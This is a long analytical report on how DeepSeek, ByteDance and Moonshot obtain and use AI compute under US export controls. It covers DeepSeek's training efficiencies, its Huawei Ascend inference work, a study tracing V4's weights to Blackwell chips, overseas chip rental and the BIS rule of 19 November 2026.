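Training in 8-bit numbers saves arithmetic time, memory and some traffic. A chip can do about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, but shorter numbers are less precise, and rounding errors can spoil a long run. DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for most multiplications and longer ones for sensitive steps, such as adding up results and storing the master copy of the weights. It also gave each small block of numbers its own scale, so that one very large value would not wipe out the detail in other blocks. In DeepSeek's tests, the training loss, a measure of the model's errors, stayed within 0.25 per cent of the 16-bit result. DeepSeek also sends tokens to their experts in 8-bit form, which halves that part of the traffic.

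The fourth method, communication scheduling, reduces the delay from slower links. DeepSeek had each chip compute on one batch while sending and receiving data for another. As an invented example, suppose a step needs 6 milliseconds of arithmetic and 4 of transfers on an H800, and faster links would cut the transfers to 2. If a chip does one after the other, the step takes 10 milliseconds on the H800 and 8 on the chip with faster links. If it does both at once, the step takes 6 milliseconds on either chip. The slower links add no time as long as the transfers take less time than the arithmetic.

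DeepSeek also limited how far data had to travel. Its machines held eight H800s each, and the links between machines gave each chip about 50 gigabytes a second. Links inside a machine were about three times faster, even after Nvidia's cut. The router may therefore send a token to experts in at most four machines, and the faster internal links distribute it within each machine. The engineers reserved 20 of the 132 processor cores on each chip, about 15 per cent, to manage this traffic and keep the other cores busy. They programmed the reserved cores in PTX, a low-level Nvidia language beneath CUDA.

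| Method | What it mainly saves | Does it answer the H800's slower links? |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts | Arithmetic | No, it adds traffic between chips |
| Multi-head latent attention | Memory during inference | No |
| 8-bit training | Arithmetic time and memory | Partly, by halving some of the traffic |
| Communication scheduling | Time spent waiting for data | Yes |

V3 also learns to predict more than one token ahead, but this helped less with training. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a later DeepSeek paper, describes faster inference as the main benefit of this feature.

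The table gives limited support to the claim that export controls made DeepSeek inventive. Both mixture-of-experts and latent attention were already in V2, the previous model, and would save money on any chip. Only the communication work looks like a response to a rule, and even there the limit of four machines concerns the links between machines, which the American controls had not slowed. In its one direct statement of constraint, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* says the company designed its network for up to 16,384 chips but installed just over 2,000 because of policy and regulatory restrictions.

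These savings made it harder for DeepSeek to leave Nvidia. PTX code runs only on Nvidia hardware, and the traffic schedule depends on the H800's number of cores and link speeds. According to Cunningham, Huawei's Ascend 910C also has no native support for the 8-bit floating-point numbers DeepSeek trains in, so the company has had to convert its models to 8-bit integers to run them on that chip.

### Trouble with Ascend in 2025

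DeepSeek's first known attempt to train a major model on Huawei chips failed. In August 2025, the *Financial Times* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Chinese authorities had encouraged the company to use Huawei's Ascend chips for the successor to R1. DeepSeek ran into persistent technical problems and never completed a successful training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to its offices. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Ascend for inference. The newspaper's sources blamed the technical problems for delaying the model, which DeepSeek had planned to release in May.

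Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* gives another explanation, citing a report by The Information that DeepSeek held back its new model because it lacked the chips to serve users without slowdowns. Washington had stopped sales of the H20, an inference chip, in April. Both explanations may be true, since a company can have trouble training a model and also expect trouble running it. More H20s would have solved the problem of running the model, but the training problem needed better Huawei hardware or software.

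When DeepSeek released V3.1 in August 2025, it said the model's 8-bit number format was meant for Chinese chips that would soon appear. Huawei's next series, the Ascend 950, supports 8-bit floating-point numbers directly, which removes one source of porting work. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) notes that Ascend and Cambricon chips had begun to run inference for leading open-weight models in China, and that a few developers had begun training on domestic chips.

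### V4 and the queue for Ascend chips

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026, in two sizes. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion per token, while V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. NVIDIA says V4 needs 73 per cent less arithmetic per token in inference than DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, and 90 per cent less memory for the cache.

Huawei announced that its Ascend systems supported V4 for inference from the first day, according to Capacity's *DeepSeek V4 triggers scramble for Huawei AI chips* (2026). *DeepSeek Snubs Nvidia for Huawei* reports that DeepSeek had helped by giving Chinese chipmakers an early version to test while withholding it from Nvidia and AMD. The advantage from this head start was limited, because Nvidia users also had working recipes for running V4 on the day of its release.

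China AI Dispatch's *The Co-Design* goes further and argues that DeepSeek built V4 for Huawei's chip rather than porting it afterwards. The claim is third-hand, coming through a Chinese article about a paywalled SemiAnalysis study. Even if it is right, it doesn't show which chips DeepSeek used to train V4, because a developer can design a model for inference on one company's chip and still train it on another's.

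DeepSeek's software worked on Huawei's Ascend chips, but the company did not have enough of them. On the day it released V4, DeepSeek warned that the model's throughput would be limited until Huawei's Ascend 950PR systems shipped in volume in the second half of the year (Chow and Chen, *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China's AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model*). It expected to cut the price of V4-Pro sharply once they did. DeepSeek therefore had to wait at least two months, and perhaps eight, for hardware that its model already supported.

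V4 also increased demand for Huawei's chips. Capacity, citing three people who spoke to Reuters, reported that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba approached Huawei about new orders for the Ascend 950 within days of the release. Cloud companies and firms that rent out chips did the same. By showing that a leading model ran well on the 950, DeepSeek had given larger companies a reason to compete with it for Huawei's limited supply.

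### What 16,000 Huawei chips can do

The best indication of DeepSeek's Huawei supply is a leaked transcript, which spread online, of a session in July 2026 in which Liang answered prospective investors' questions for about four hours. He reportedly said that DeepSeek had an allocation of roughly 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the successor to Hopper. DeepSeek has not published the transcript. Bloomberg reported that the company paused a further funding round and that Liang was unhappy about the disclosure, which suggests that the meeting took place but does not verify each number.

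Cunningham tested Liang's four-to-one ratio against chip specifications, published benchmarks and his own model of how the systems perform, and found that the ratio depends on the task. His ratios use the GB300 as the Nvidia chip, and the last column below applies them to the reported allocation.

| Task | Ascend 950-class chips needed to match one Nvidia GB300 | What 16,000 Ascend chips would equal |
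|---|---|---|
| Holding and moving data in memory | about 2 | about 8,000 GB300s |
| Inference | 3–5 | 3,200–5,300 |
| Training a leading model | 8–10 | 1,600–2,000 |

The gap is smallest where memory is the bottleneck and largest where arithmetic and constant communication limit speed, as in training. In inference, the chip must read the model and the cache from memory for each new token, so a slower processor with decent memory does fairly well.

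Cunningham estimates that the 16,000 chips, if used for inference, could process 11–17 trillion tokens a day serving only V4-Flash, or 3.1–4.8 trillion serving only V4-Pro. He infers from prices and revenue that paying customers need about 3–10 trillion. He also estimates that V4-Flash handles 70 per cent of the traffic from AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps. If the same share applied to all traffic, the chips could process roughly 6–10 trillion tokens a day. That would cover most of the estimated demand but leave little spare for other work or for the free chat service, which the demand figure omits.

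All of these figures come from one analyst's model, and software can change them quickly. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026), published for SemiAnalysis, tracked V4's inference on Huawei, Nvidia and AMD systems and reported a hundredfold improvement in performance within 26 days. Comparisons of chips in the first weeks after a release may therefore mostly reflect which company's engineers have had more time to work on the software.

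### DeepInfer and inference on Ascend

By November 2026 DeepSeek had adapted some of its software infrastructure to Chinese processors, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). On 1 December it published DeepInfer, the software it uses to run its models for customers. The published version supports both Nvidia chips and the Ascend 950, and DeepSeek said the system already serves large volumes of V4.1-Flash traffic on Ascend.

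According to production figures released by DeepSeek and reported by Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, each Ascend 950DT chip brings in 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour at off-peak prices with an average input of 98,000 tokens. Inputs that long are typical of software agents that reread a large body of code or documents at each step, and they require a lot of memory.

The revenue figure is a poor guide to speed or profit. Providers usually charge different prices for new input, repeated input and output, so calculating how many tokens a chip processes requires knowing the mix. DeepSeek's cost per chip is also missing. The published code covers only offline inference, which processes stored requests in batches. Outsiders can use it to check that the software runs on Ascend, but not to verify the company's claims about live traffic.

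Even so, this is the strongest evidence that DeepSeek has diversified. The company has code that runs on two suppliers' chips, reports that customers use the second supplier's chips, and has published enough for others to test part of the claim. If it lost access to Nvidia hardware, it could probably keep much of its service running on the Huawei chips it reportedly has. It would then depend on Huawei alone, and American controls on chipmaking equipment limit Huawei's output too.

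### Post-training on Ascend

Post-training is harder than inference but easier than pre-training. Much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers, a scoring system grades them, and the developer adjusts the model towards the better ones. Writing the answers is inference and, according to Cunningham, takes most of the time. Adjusting the model is training, and a company could in principle do the two steps on different chips.

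Post-training has also become a larger source of progress than it was when V3's post-training took 5,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek updated V4-Flash at the end of July 2026 without changing its design or size, and attributed the gains entirely to more post-training. The company said the small model now beat the preview of V4-Pro on several coding and agent tests. DeepSeek did not disclose which chips it had used.

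More direct evidence comes from a team that did not include DeepSeek. In June 2026, a team that included Huawei, the Harbin Institute of Technology's Shenzhen campus and two Shenzhen research institutes announced that it had post-trained V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs, updating all of the model's parameters. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) traces the announcement to a social media post by the Shenzhen government. If accurate, the result makes it technically credible that DeepSeek could do the same, but the post gave no measure of how long the work took or how good the refined model was.

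According to Cunningham, Reuters also reported that DeepSeek used Ascend chips for some of V4's training, but did not establish which stage. Post-training is the most likely, given the difficulty of each stage and the failed attempt in 2025.

### The plan to pre-train V5 on Ascend

DeepSeek has not announced a completed pre-training run on Ascend for any of its main models. Epoch AI's best guess in *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) is that, across the industry, Chinese laboratories often use domestic chips for inference but rarely for pre-training large models.

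DeepSeek may try again with its next model, V5. On 3 November 2026 the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily, citing several industry sources, reported that the company planned to train V5 on Ascend chips, which had until then mainly run finished models. *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) describes the Ascend 950 as the planned core training hardware. DeepSeek has not confirmed the plan.

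Another Chinese company's claim suggests that the plan is feasible. Meituan, a food-delivery and local-services group, said in June 2026 that it had trained LongCat 2.0, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 domestic chips. Cunningham calculated how much arithmetic the run needed and found the account consistent. He estimated that the run would have taken about 33 days on chips similar to Huawei's older Ascend 910B. But Meituan did not publish how efficiently the chips worked or how often they failed, and the model performs below the leading ones.

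For a large modern training run, DeepSeek would need more chips than Liang described, or a long time. Cunningham's example of such a run is Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot that uses about twice as many parameters per token as V4-Pro. He estimates that 27,000 Ascend 950DTs could pre-train it in 90 days. At that rate, 16,000 chips would need about five months, during which they could not serve customers. This covers only the final run, not the experiments before it.

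The reported timing makes failure riskier than it was in 2025, when DeepSeek could go back to Nvidia after its attempt failed. By the end of November 2026, Nvidia had halted its shipments to China, and renting chips abroad on a large scale required a licence. DeepSeek can still use the Nvidia chips it owns, but it would have fewer ways to catch up after a second failure. A cautious version of the plan would pre-train smaller models on Ascend first and keep the Nvidia chips available for V5 in case those runs went badly.

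### The allegation about banned chips

The account so far relies on DeepSeek's own statements about its Nvidia hardware. Several reports and officials have alleged that the company also trained on chips that the United States bars Nvidia from selling to China.

In December 2025 The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* reported that DeepSeek was using several thousand Blackwell chips to develop a new model. Nvidia disputed the report, according to Torre News' *Nvidia refutes report that China's DeepSeek is using its banned Blackwell AI chips* (2025). Two months later a senior Trump administration official made the same allegation about the model that became V4. The official would not say how the government knew, according to ARY News' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*. DeepSeek did not respond to requests for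 comment, and Nvidia declined to comment.

The first public technical evidence came on 12 November 2026 from Unemployment Labs, a non-profit research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue. It looked for traces of hardware in the published weights of Chinese models.

Before training begins, a developer fills the model with random numbers. A formula generates them from a chosen number, the seed, so the same seed always gives the same sequence. But a GPU divides the work among its cores, and the number of cores affects where each value ends up. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using*, Hopper chips have 132 cores, and Blackwell chips have 148 or 152 depending on the version. Training changes most of the values but leaves a few almost untouched. The researchers searched for the seed and core count that would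 reproduce those few.

Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026), a Vietnamese report, says DePue's group tried about 6 trillion combinations of seed and chip. For V4-Flash, the group ran the procedure on a Blackwell B300, which reproduced 461 of the 469 rows of weights it chose to test, 445 of them exactly. An H100 could not reproduce them. V4-Pro matched the 152-core version of Blackwell. V3 matched Hopper, which fits DeepSeek's account of using H800s, although the method cannot distinguish an H800 from an H100. Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise* reports that the method was also right for all 24 models the group tested whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

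The match for V4-Flash is unlikely to be a coincidence. But the random numbers identify only the chip that generated the model's starting values, and a developer could then move the model to other hardware, so the match shows less than many headlines suggested. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) quotes the researchers as writing that the pattern "supports, without proving, the inference that Blackwell also performed the training". The inference is reasonable because developers have little reason to start a model on one kind of chip and train it on another. The researchers also estimated that V4-Pro needed thousands of Blackwell chips for two to three months, but they have little confidence in such estimates, which depend on assumptions that cannot be confirmed from the weights.

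Independent checking has been limited. DePue said that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had verified the results, but he did not name the researchers. Two days after publication, the public code included data for five sets of weights but none for V4-Pro. No outside group had repeated all the tests on physical chips. The companies in the study had not commented when The Vanguard wrote about it.

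The study also does not show whether DeepSeek broke any rule, since Chinese firms could rent Blackwell chips in countries such as Malaysia, where Nvidia was allowed to ship them (Mahadik, 2026, *How Nvidia's export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models*). The American official had predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical signs of its American chips before releasing V4. Such signs evidently remained in the weights, either because the company had nothing to hide or because it did not know they were there.

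If DeepSeek did pre-train V4 on Blackwell chips, V4 does not show what the company can do with restricted hardware, and it cannot support the argument that Chinese developers have learned to manage without the best American chips. V3 would remain an example of absorption, because its weights match the generation of chip that DeepSeek says it used. The move to Huawei would be narrower, since DeepSeek would have added a second supplier for inference but still depended on Nvidia for pre-training, the hardest stage. If DeepSeek rented the Blackwell chips abroad, this would be a case of relocation, and if it used smuggled ones, evasion.

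The evidence available on 4 December 2026 suggests that DeepSeek used Blackwell chips for at least part of V4's pre-training, but it does not establish whether this was legal. If V4 was instead trained on Hopper or Ascend chips, DeepSeek's methods are more impressive than they appear, and V5 is a smaller leap.

### Did efficiency replace compute?

DeepSeek's record supports both sides of a common argument about export controls. One side holds that the controls matter less now because better methods let a developer train a strong model on a small cluster. The other replies that efficient methods make each additional chip more productive, so developers that use them want more chips.

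Which side is right depends on whether the amount of work is fixed. If DeepSeek had to serve a set number of users with a model of a set size, a 73 per cent cut in arithmetic per token would let it give up most of its chips. DeepSeek has instead used the saved computation to do more. V4-Pro has more than twice as many parameters as V3 and uses a third more of them per token. It can also read texts of a million tokens, against 128,000 for V3. Lower prices attract more users, and agents consume far more tokens than people typing questions. V4 was much cheaper to run than its predecessor, but DeepSeek still had to ration it because it lacked chips.

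DeepSeek's communication work on the H800 is an exception, because its software made up for the chip's slower links by overlapping data transfers with arithmetic. The same technique would help less on an H100, which has faster links. Of all DeepSeek's engineering, this work came closest to fully offsetting a restriction, but the restriction was mild, since the H800 was otherwise nearly as good as the H100.

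Hugging Face argues that scarcity probably encouraged many of the innovations that Chinese developers have published. That is plausible, and it is consistent with strong demand for chips. Liang complained of the chip shortage in 2024, five months before V3 made DeepSeek famous for training with relatively few chips. DeepSeek has since sought thousands of Huawei chips and, if the weights study is right, has also used Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Either way, efficiency seems to have done more to raise the value of compute to DeepSeek than to replace it.

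## ByteDance and Moonshot: renting Nvidia chips abroad

After Washington stopped the sale of Nvidia's best chips to China, ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, and Moonshot, the Beijing laboratory behind the Kimi models, kept training on them by renting them in other countries. Their software still ran on CUDA, so they did not have to port it.

Renting abroad protects a developer from its own government's restrictions as well as from some local problems. In November 2025, Chinese regulators barred ByteDance, which had bought more Nvidia chips that year than any other Chinese company, from using them in its new data centres, according to a report by The Information cited in Asia Financial's *Nvidia’s Biggest Chinese Buyer Can No Longer Use Its Chips For AI*. The ban did not cover data centres in Malaysia. But every foreign site still depended on Nvidia, and on the United States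 allowing Nvidia's chips to serve Chinese customers.

Renting chips abroad diversifies ByteDance's compute, because the company also owns a large stock of chips in China and could move some work back. Moonshot rents the compute it trains on and prefers overseas providers, so it is closer to relocating.

### Training in someone else's data centre

Chinese developers usually lease capacity from data centres that non-Chinese companies own and run. Ownership matters because, from November 2023, an exporter needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, even one outside China. A Malaysian operator could buy the same chips without a licence and sell time on them.

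Mint's *Chinese AI firms use foreign data centres for chips* describes one such job in early 2025. Four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with 80 terabytes of training data on hard drives, because sending that much over the internet could have taken months. Their employer, which the article does not name, had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips there. The engineers had spent more than eight weeks in China preparing the data and the training program, knowing that large changes would be hard after they left. They planned to take the finished model home, which is easy because a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 takes up less than a terabyte at one byte per parameter.

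### Why renting looked lawful

The legal basis was a letter from the early days of cloud computing, in which BIS (2009) told a company that selling computational capacity was not subject to the export rules, because the seller ships no goods, software or technology to the user. The seller did not have to ask a customer's nationality. Exceptions applied if, for instance, the seller also supplied controlled software or knew that it was helping someone build missiles. The company had described a service in which it could not see what its customers were running, which differs from leasing a cluster to one AI laboratory for months. But the reasoning that nothing crosses a border applies to both.

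The October 2023 rule required a licence for advanced chips sent to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China, introducing the phrase now in dispute. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the rule did not expressly include chips whose computing power a data centre sold to such an entity.

Later guidance suggested that it did not. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes a May 2025 policy statement on data centres that train models for Chinese companies. BIS called such training a red flag, meaning a warning sign of possible military-intelligence use or work on weapons of mass destruction, but did not impose a general ban. In April 2026 the House Select Committee on the CCP, which deals with competition with China, described restrictions on cloud access to advanced chips as "non-existent"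 and asked Congress to create some. A month later, BIS confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the parent-company test still applied to chip exports. It also told bona fide data-centre operators that they could keep using the chips they had "until further notice".

In November, BIS asserted in the preamble to its new rule that the 2023 requirement "is not, and has never been limited" to chips destined for the Chinese companies themselves. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS now says the requirement always applied if a Chinese company was the direct or indirect purchaser of the chips, or the remote user of more than 50 per cent of the data centre's compute. BIS advised companies that had broken the requirement under this interpretation to report themselves.

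The best evidence against this reading is that, as WilmerHale points out, BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over this kind of access. The bill has not become law, and BIS would hardly have needed it if it already had that power. In BIS's favour, "for an entity" is wider than "to an entity", and a data centre that buys its chips to serve one Chinese tenant has arguably bought them for that tenant. The claim is therefore strongest against large dedicated clusters of the kind ByteDance reportedly used, and much weaker against a laboratory that rented a small part of a shared facility.

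### ByteDance's compute abroad and at home

The largest reported ByteDance project abroad is with Aolani Cloud, a small Singapore-based company that buys AI chips and rents them out. The House committee cites reports that Aolani was deploying about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia for ByteDance, equal by TPP to about 82,000 H100s. The build-out was worth more than $2.5 billion, while Aolani's hardware before the deal was worth about $100 million. ByteDance also uses Malaysian facilities run by Bridge Data Centres and is the biggest customer of another operator, DayOne, according to NDTV's *Billions In Data Centre Deals Grind To Halt After Chip Curbs*. It rented from American companies too. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 interview, the analyst Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis named ByteDance as a top customer of Oracle and Google.

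The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* gives two estimates of the overseas AI compute of Chinese companies as a whole. Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, estimates that roughly 30 per cent of their AI compute is overseas. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think-tank, projected before the November rule that their overseas compute would grow from the equivalent of about 1 million H100s at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later.

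Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* adds that the institute expected the overseas share to be a quarter at the end of 2026 and a third at the end of 2027. If the institute measured both in the same way, Chinese companies' total compute would grow from about 4 million to 8.4 million H100-equivalents, and overseas sites would supply 1.8 million of the extra 4.4 million, or about 40 per cent. The rule thus threatens a larger share of next year's growth than of the compute Chinese firms have now.

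Published figures for ByteDance's spending vary widely, and all come from unnamed sources. *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026) reported in May that the company had raised its capital budget for the year by at least a quarter. By July the *Financial Times* put the AI infrastructure budget at about 200 billion yuan ($29.4 billion), according to Exame's *Na China sem ChatGPT e Claude, a IA favorita* (2026). Bloomberg's sources put 2026 spending at up to $70 billion, more than double the 2025 total, and The Straits Times' *ByteDance seeks almost $26 billion in its largest offshore loan* (2026) reported that spending could reach $100 billion in 2027. The larger sums are plans under consideration.

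Feng reported that ByteDance was spending a larger share of its chip budget on Chinese chips to reduce political risk and comply with Beijing's wishes. The House committee says Chinese technology companies train their most advanced models on American chips abroad and use domestic chips largely for less demanding inference. Under that arrangement, ByteDance has a second supplier for inference but still trains on Nvidia chips.

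ByteDance also wants its own chips. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, plans to lead China in every layer of AI, including processors, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by Exame. ByteDance needs a foundry to produce them, and the November rule tightened the conditions for foreign foundries that make advanced chips to Chinese designs. SMIC, China's leading foundry, is already running at 98 per cent of capacity, according to a Maybank analyst quoted in The Straits Times. ByteDance's own chip would therefore compete for production with the other Chinese chips it wants to buy.

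### The rule of 19 November 2026

The rule's main provision requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere outside the United States, if the supplier knows that the centre gives Chinese companies access to more than 12,000,000 TPP. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, and

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96,

so a data centre can offer Chinese customers 757 H100s without a licence, and the 758th takes it over the limit. The press usually rounds this to 750. For the newer B200, with a TPP of 36,000, the most a centre can offer is 333.

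The limit is far below what Chinese developers have been renting. Shortly before the rule, for example, Moonshot was in talks with at least one European data centre about clusters of 8,000 or more Blackwell chips, according to a CNBC report cited in *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* (Tom's Hardware).

| Reported arrangement | Chips | Total TPP | Multiple of the limit | Source |
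|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed Chinese developer in Malaysia, 2025 | 2,400, if each of the 300 servers held eight H100s | 38 million | 3 | Mint |
| Cluster that Moonshot sought in Europe, 2026 | 8,000, if all were B200s | 288 million | 24 | Tom's Hardware |
| ByteDance's cluster with Aolani in Malaysia | about 36,000 B200s | 1.3 billion | 108 | House Select Committee on the CCP |

At the speed DeepSeek reported for V3, 757 H100s would finish that model's pre-training in about five months. Training today's largest models would take too long. Cunningham's estimates for Moonshot's Kimi K3 imply a 90-day run on roughly 2,700 to 3,400 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The limit allows 222 chips of that class, which would need between three and nearly four years for the same run.

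Splitting a large training run between sites does not keep a developer under the limit, because the sites must be linked and the rule adds together "linked data centers". These are sites that pool resources or balance work over a network, and Morrison Foerster notes that digital links count. Inference requests are independent of each other, so a developer could apparently serve users from several unconnected sites, each below the limit, though the 50 per cent test would still apply to each site.

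The 50 per cent test and the TPP limit apply to different arrangements. In a hypothetical case, if a Norwegian data centre with 10,000 H100s rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese laboratory, the laboratory has only a tenth of the centre's compute, but its 15.8 million TPP is over the limit. If a small centre rents all of its 600 H100s to the same laboratory, the total of 9.5 million TPP is under the limit, but BIS would treat the laboratory as the primary user.

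Companies cannot avoid the rule through subsidiaries, because it applies based on where the ultimate parent is headquartered. The developer that sent its engineers to Malaysia had first rented through a Singaporean subsidiary and later set up a Malaysian one, which the companies involved thought might attract less scrutiny, but neither would now get around the rule. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule also covers customers from other countries that train or provide models for a Chinese company. Chip sellers must obtain evidence of how a data centre screens its customers, and if the centre refuses to provide it, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use.

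The rule also covers chips that are already installed. Data centres that served Chinese customers above the limit before 19 November have 90 days to get a licence to continue. Lin (2026), in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, reports that guidance of 1 December gave the deadline as 17 February 2027 and that BIS will consider each request individually. WilmerHale observes that the rule does not specify which prohibition these services would break without a licence, which leaves room for a legal challenge. BIS is taking public comments until 19 January.

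A separate provision requires a licence for any shipment of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. Recipients with an American parent are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore still receive chips in Malaysia, but the 12,000,000 TPP limit still applies when it rents them to ByteDance.

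The rule has two notable gaps. According to the National Law Review, chips in an American data centre have never been exported, so the text does not cover compute that a Chinese company rents inside the United States, though few Chinese developers would see that as a safer place to train. The second gap is an exemption for compute that a data centre provides exclusively for "commercial recommender systems", tools that rank or suggest products and content. TikTok's feed appears to fit that description, while Moonshot has no comparable business. ByteDance could perhaps keep foreign chips for recommendations if it separated them completely from model training, although new chips for Malaysia would still need the destination licence.

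### Lenders and Nvidia react

The first visible effect was on loans. Aolani had begun inviting banks to join a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips that ByteDance was to use at a Malaysian data centre. After the announcement, bankers at five lenders discussed pulling out or not joining, according to *Banks pause US$480 million chip loan tied to China’s ByteDance*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. Some described the loan internally as dead. Aolani said it was working with regulators and its financing partners to deliver the project in full compliance.

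The caution spread to larger deals. NDTV reported that some lenders delayed a $6.6 billion loan for Bridge Data Centres and that DayOne suspended its plans for an American stock-market listing. It also described lenders' doubts about projects for Alibaba and Tencent. More than a dozen bankers said their teams were waiting to learn how the rule would affect borrowers. Analysts at S&P Global Ratings wrote that operators and lenders would probably remain more careful even if Washington reversed the rule immediately. A developer that gets a licence may therefore still be unable to get financing for a data centre.

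In early November, about a week before BIS published its 50 per cent test, Nvidia reportedly told data-centre operators to keep their Chinese business below half. Tom's Hardware describes a ceiling of 49 per cent of capacity, while Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, describes a requirement that operators earn 51 per cent of their revenue outside China. Either limit would keep most operators under the BIS test, which may be why Nvidia set it at that level.

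Nvidia then went further than the rule required. On 26 November, the *Financial Times* reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four named South-east Asian countries (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). The rule requires only a licence for those countries, and a halt also affects local customers with no Chinese business. The American suppliers that Crosignani and colleagues studied similarly dropped Chinese customers that were not on any list.

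### What Moonshot expects to lose

Moonshot has released a major model about every six months: Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that the company expects the interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute, and that capacity available in China could not make up the difference. The person estimated that K4, which would be due in January 2027 on the six-month schedule, could slip to around the middle of that year.

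This is one unnamed person's worst-case forecast. BIS may license some of Moonshot's existing services, and the company may find other capacity. American developers' defences against distillation have also slowed Moonshot, according to another person Reuters interviewed, so a late K4 would not by itself measure the rule's effect. Reuters reports the same mix of causes for Z.ai, which has missed the planned date for its next flagship model. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Lin that the defences would hurt sooner, because they affect post-training, and that the limits on renting would matter most for the large pre-training runs behind flagship models.

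Moonshot has stepped up its search for chips to rent in Europe. When CNBC first reported the search, Moonshot mainly wanted chips for inference but had also asked about training clusters. A European site avoids the licence required for the five named countries, but the 12,000,000 TPP limit applies worldwide, so a cluster of 8,000 Blackwell chips would need a licence in Frankfurt as well as in Johor. Moonshot also scrapped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Information.

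Moonshot also plans to approach Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training, the separate source told Reuters. It would start well behind Z.ai and DeepSeek, which have been adapting their software to Ascend chips with Huawei's help. Lin quotes the analyst Paul Triolo as calling 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether domestic systems can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western developers.

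### A rich tenant and a poor one

ByteDance and Moonshot lost access to the same chips under the same rule, but ByteDance can afford more of the alternatives. Its net profit fell to about $20 billion in the first half of 2026, a drop that people familiar with its finances connected to AI spending, according to TechNode's *ByteDance’s first-half net profit reportedly fell to $20 billion* (2026). The whole Malaysian build-out with Aolani cost about an eighth of that half-year's profit. In September, ByteDance sought $20 billion from banks and raised the loan to $29.6 billion because so many wanted to lend, according to The Straits Times' *ByteDance gets $37.6b loan, Asia’s second-largest in 2026* (2026).

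Moonshot has much less to spend. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 linked Ascend chips, costs about $8 million, which Wang of Hutong considers out of reach for smaller developers. The $150 million that Moonshot was prepared to commit in Indonesia would buy 18 of these systems, or about 6,900 chips. Cunningham estimated that pre-training a model like Kimi K3 in 90 days would take 27,000 chips of a newer Ascend generation. Benjamin Ho, the Maybank analyst, expects start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax to suffer most, because they would have to rent from Chinese rivals that own data centres.

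ByteDance's wealth does not restore its access to Nvidia chips. Its loan does not affect whether BIS will license a Malaysian cluster, and the banks that lent it billions in September were reluctant in November to finance chips on its behalf. Money does help with steps that do not depend on Washington, such as ordering Ascend chips early, paying engineers to port software and keeping older chips at home. But Chinese chips are scarce, and ByteDance will compete for them with Tencent and Alibaba, which have both warned that the curbs could disrupt their plans.

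### Many sites, one supplier

Renting chips in several countries protects a developer only if it would lose access to each for a different reason. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer rents in three countries and has a one-in-ten chance of losing access to each in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of losing all three is one in a thousand. If there is also a one-in-five chance that the American government restricts remote access to Nvidia chips everywhere, the chance of losing everything rises to just over 20 per cent. Renting in a fourth country would barely lower that figure, and to lower it much, the developer would need chips that the American government does not control.

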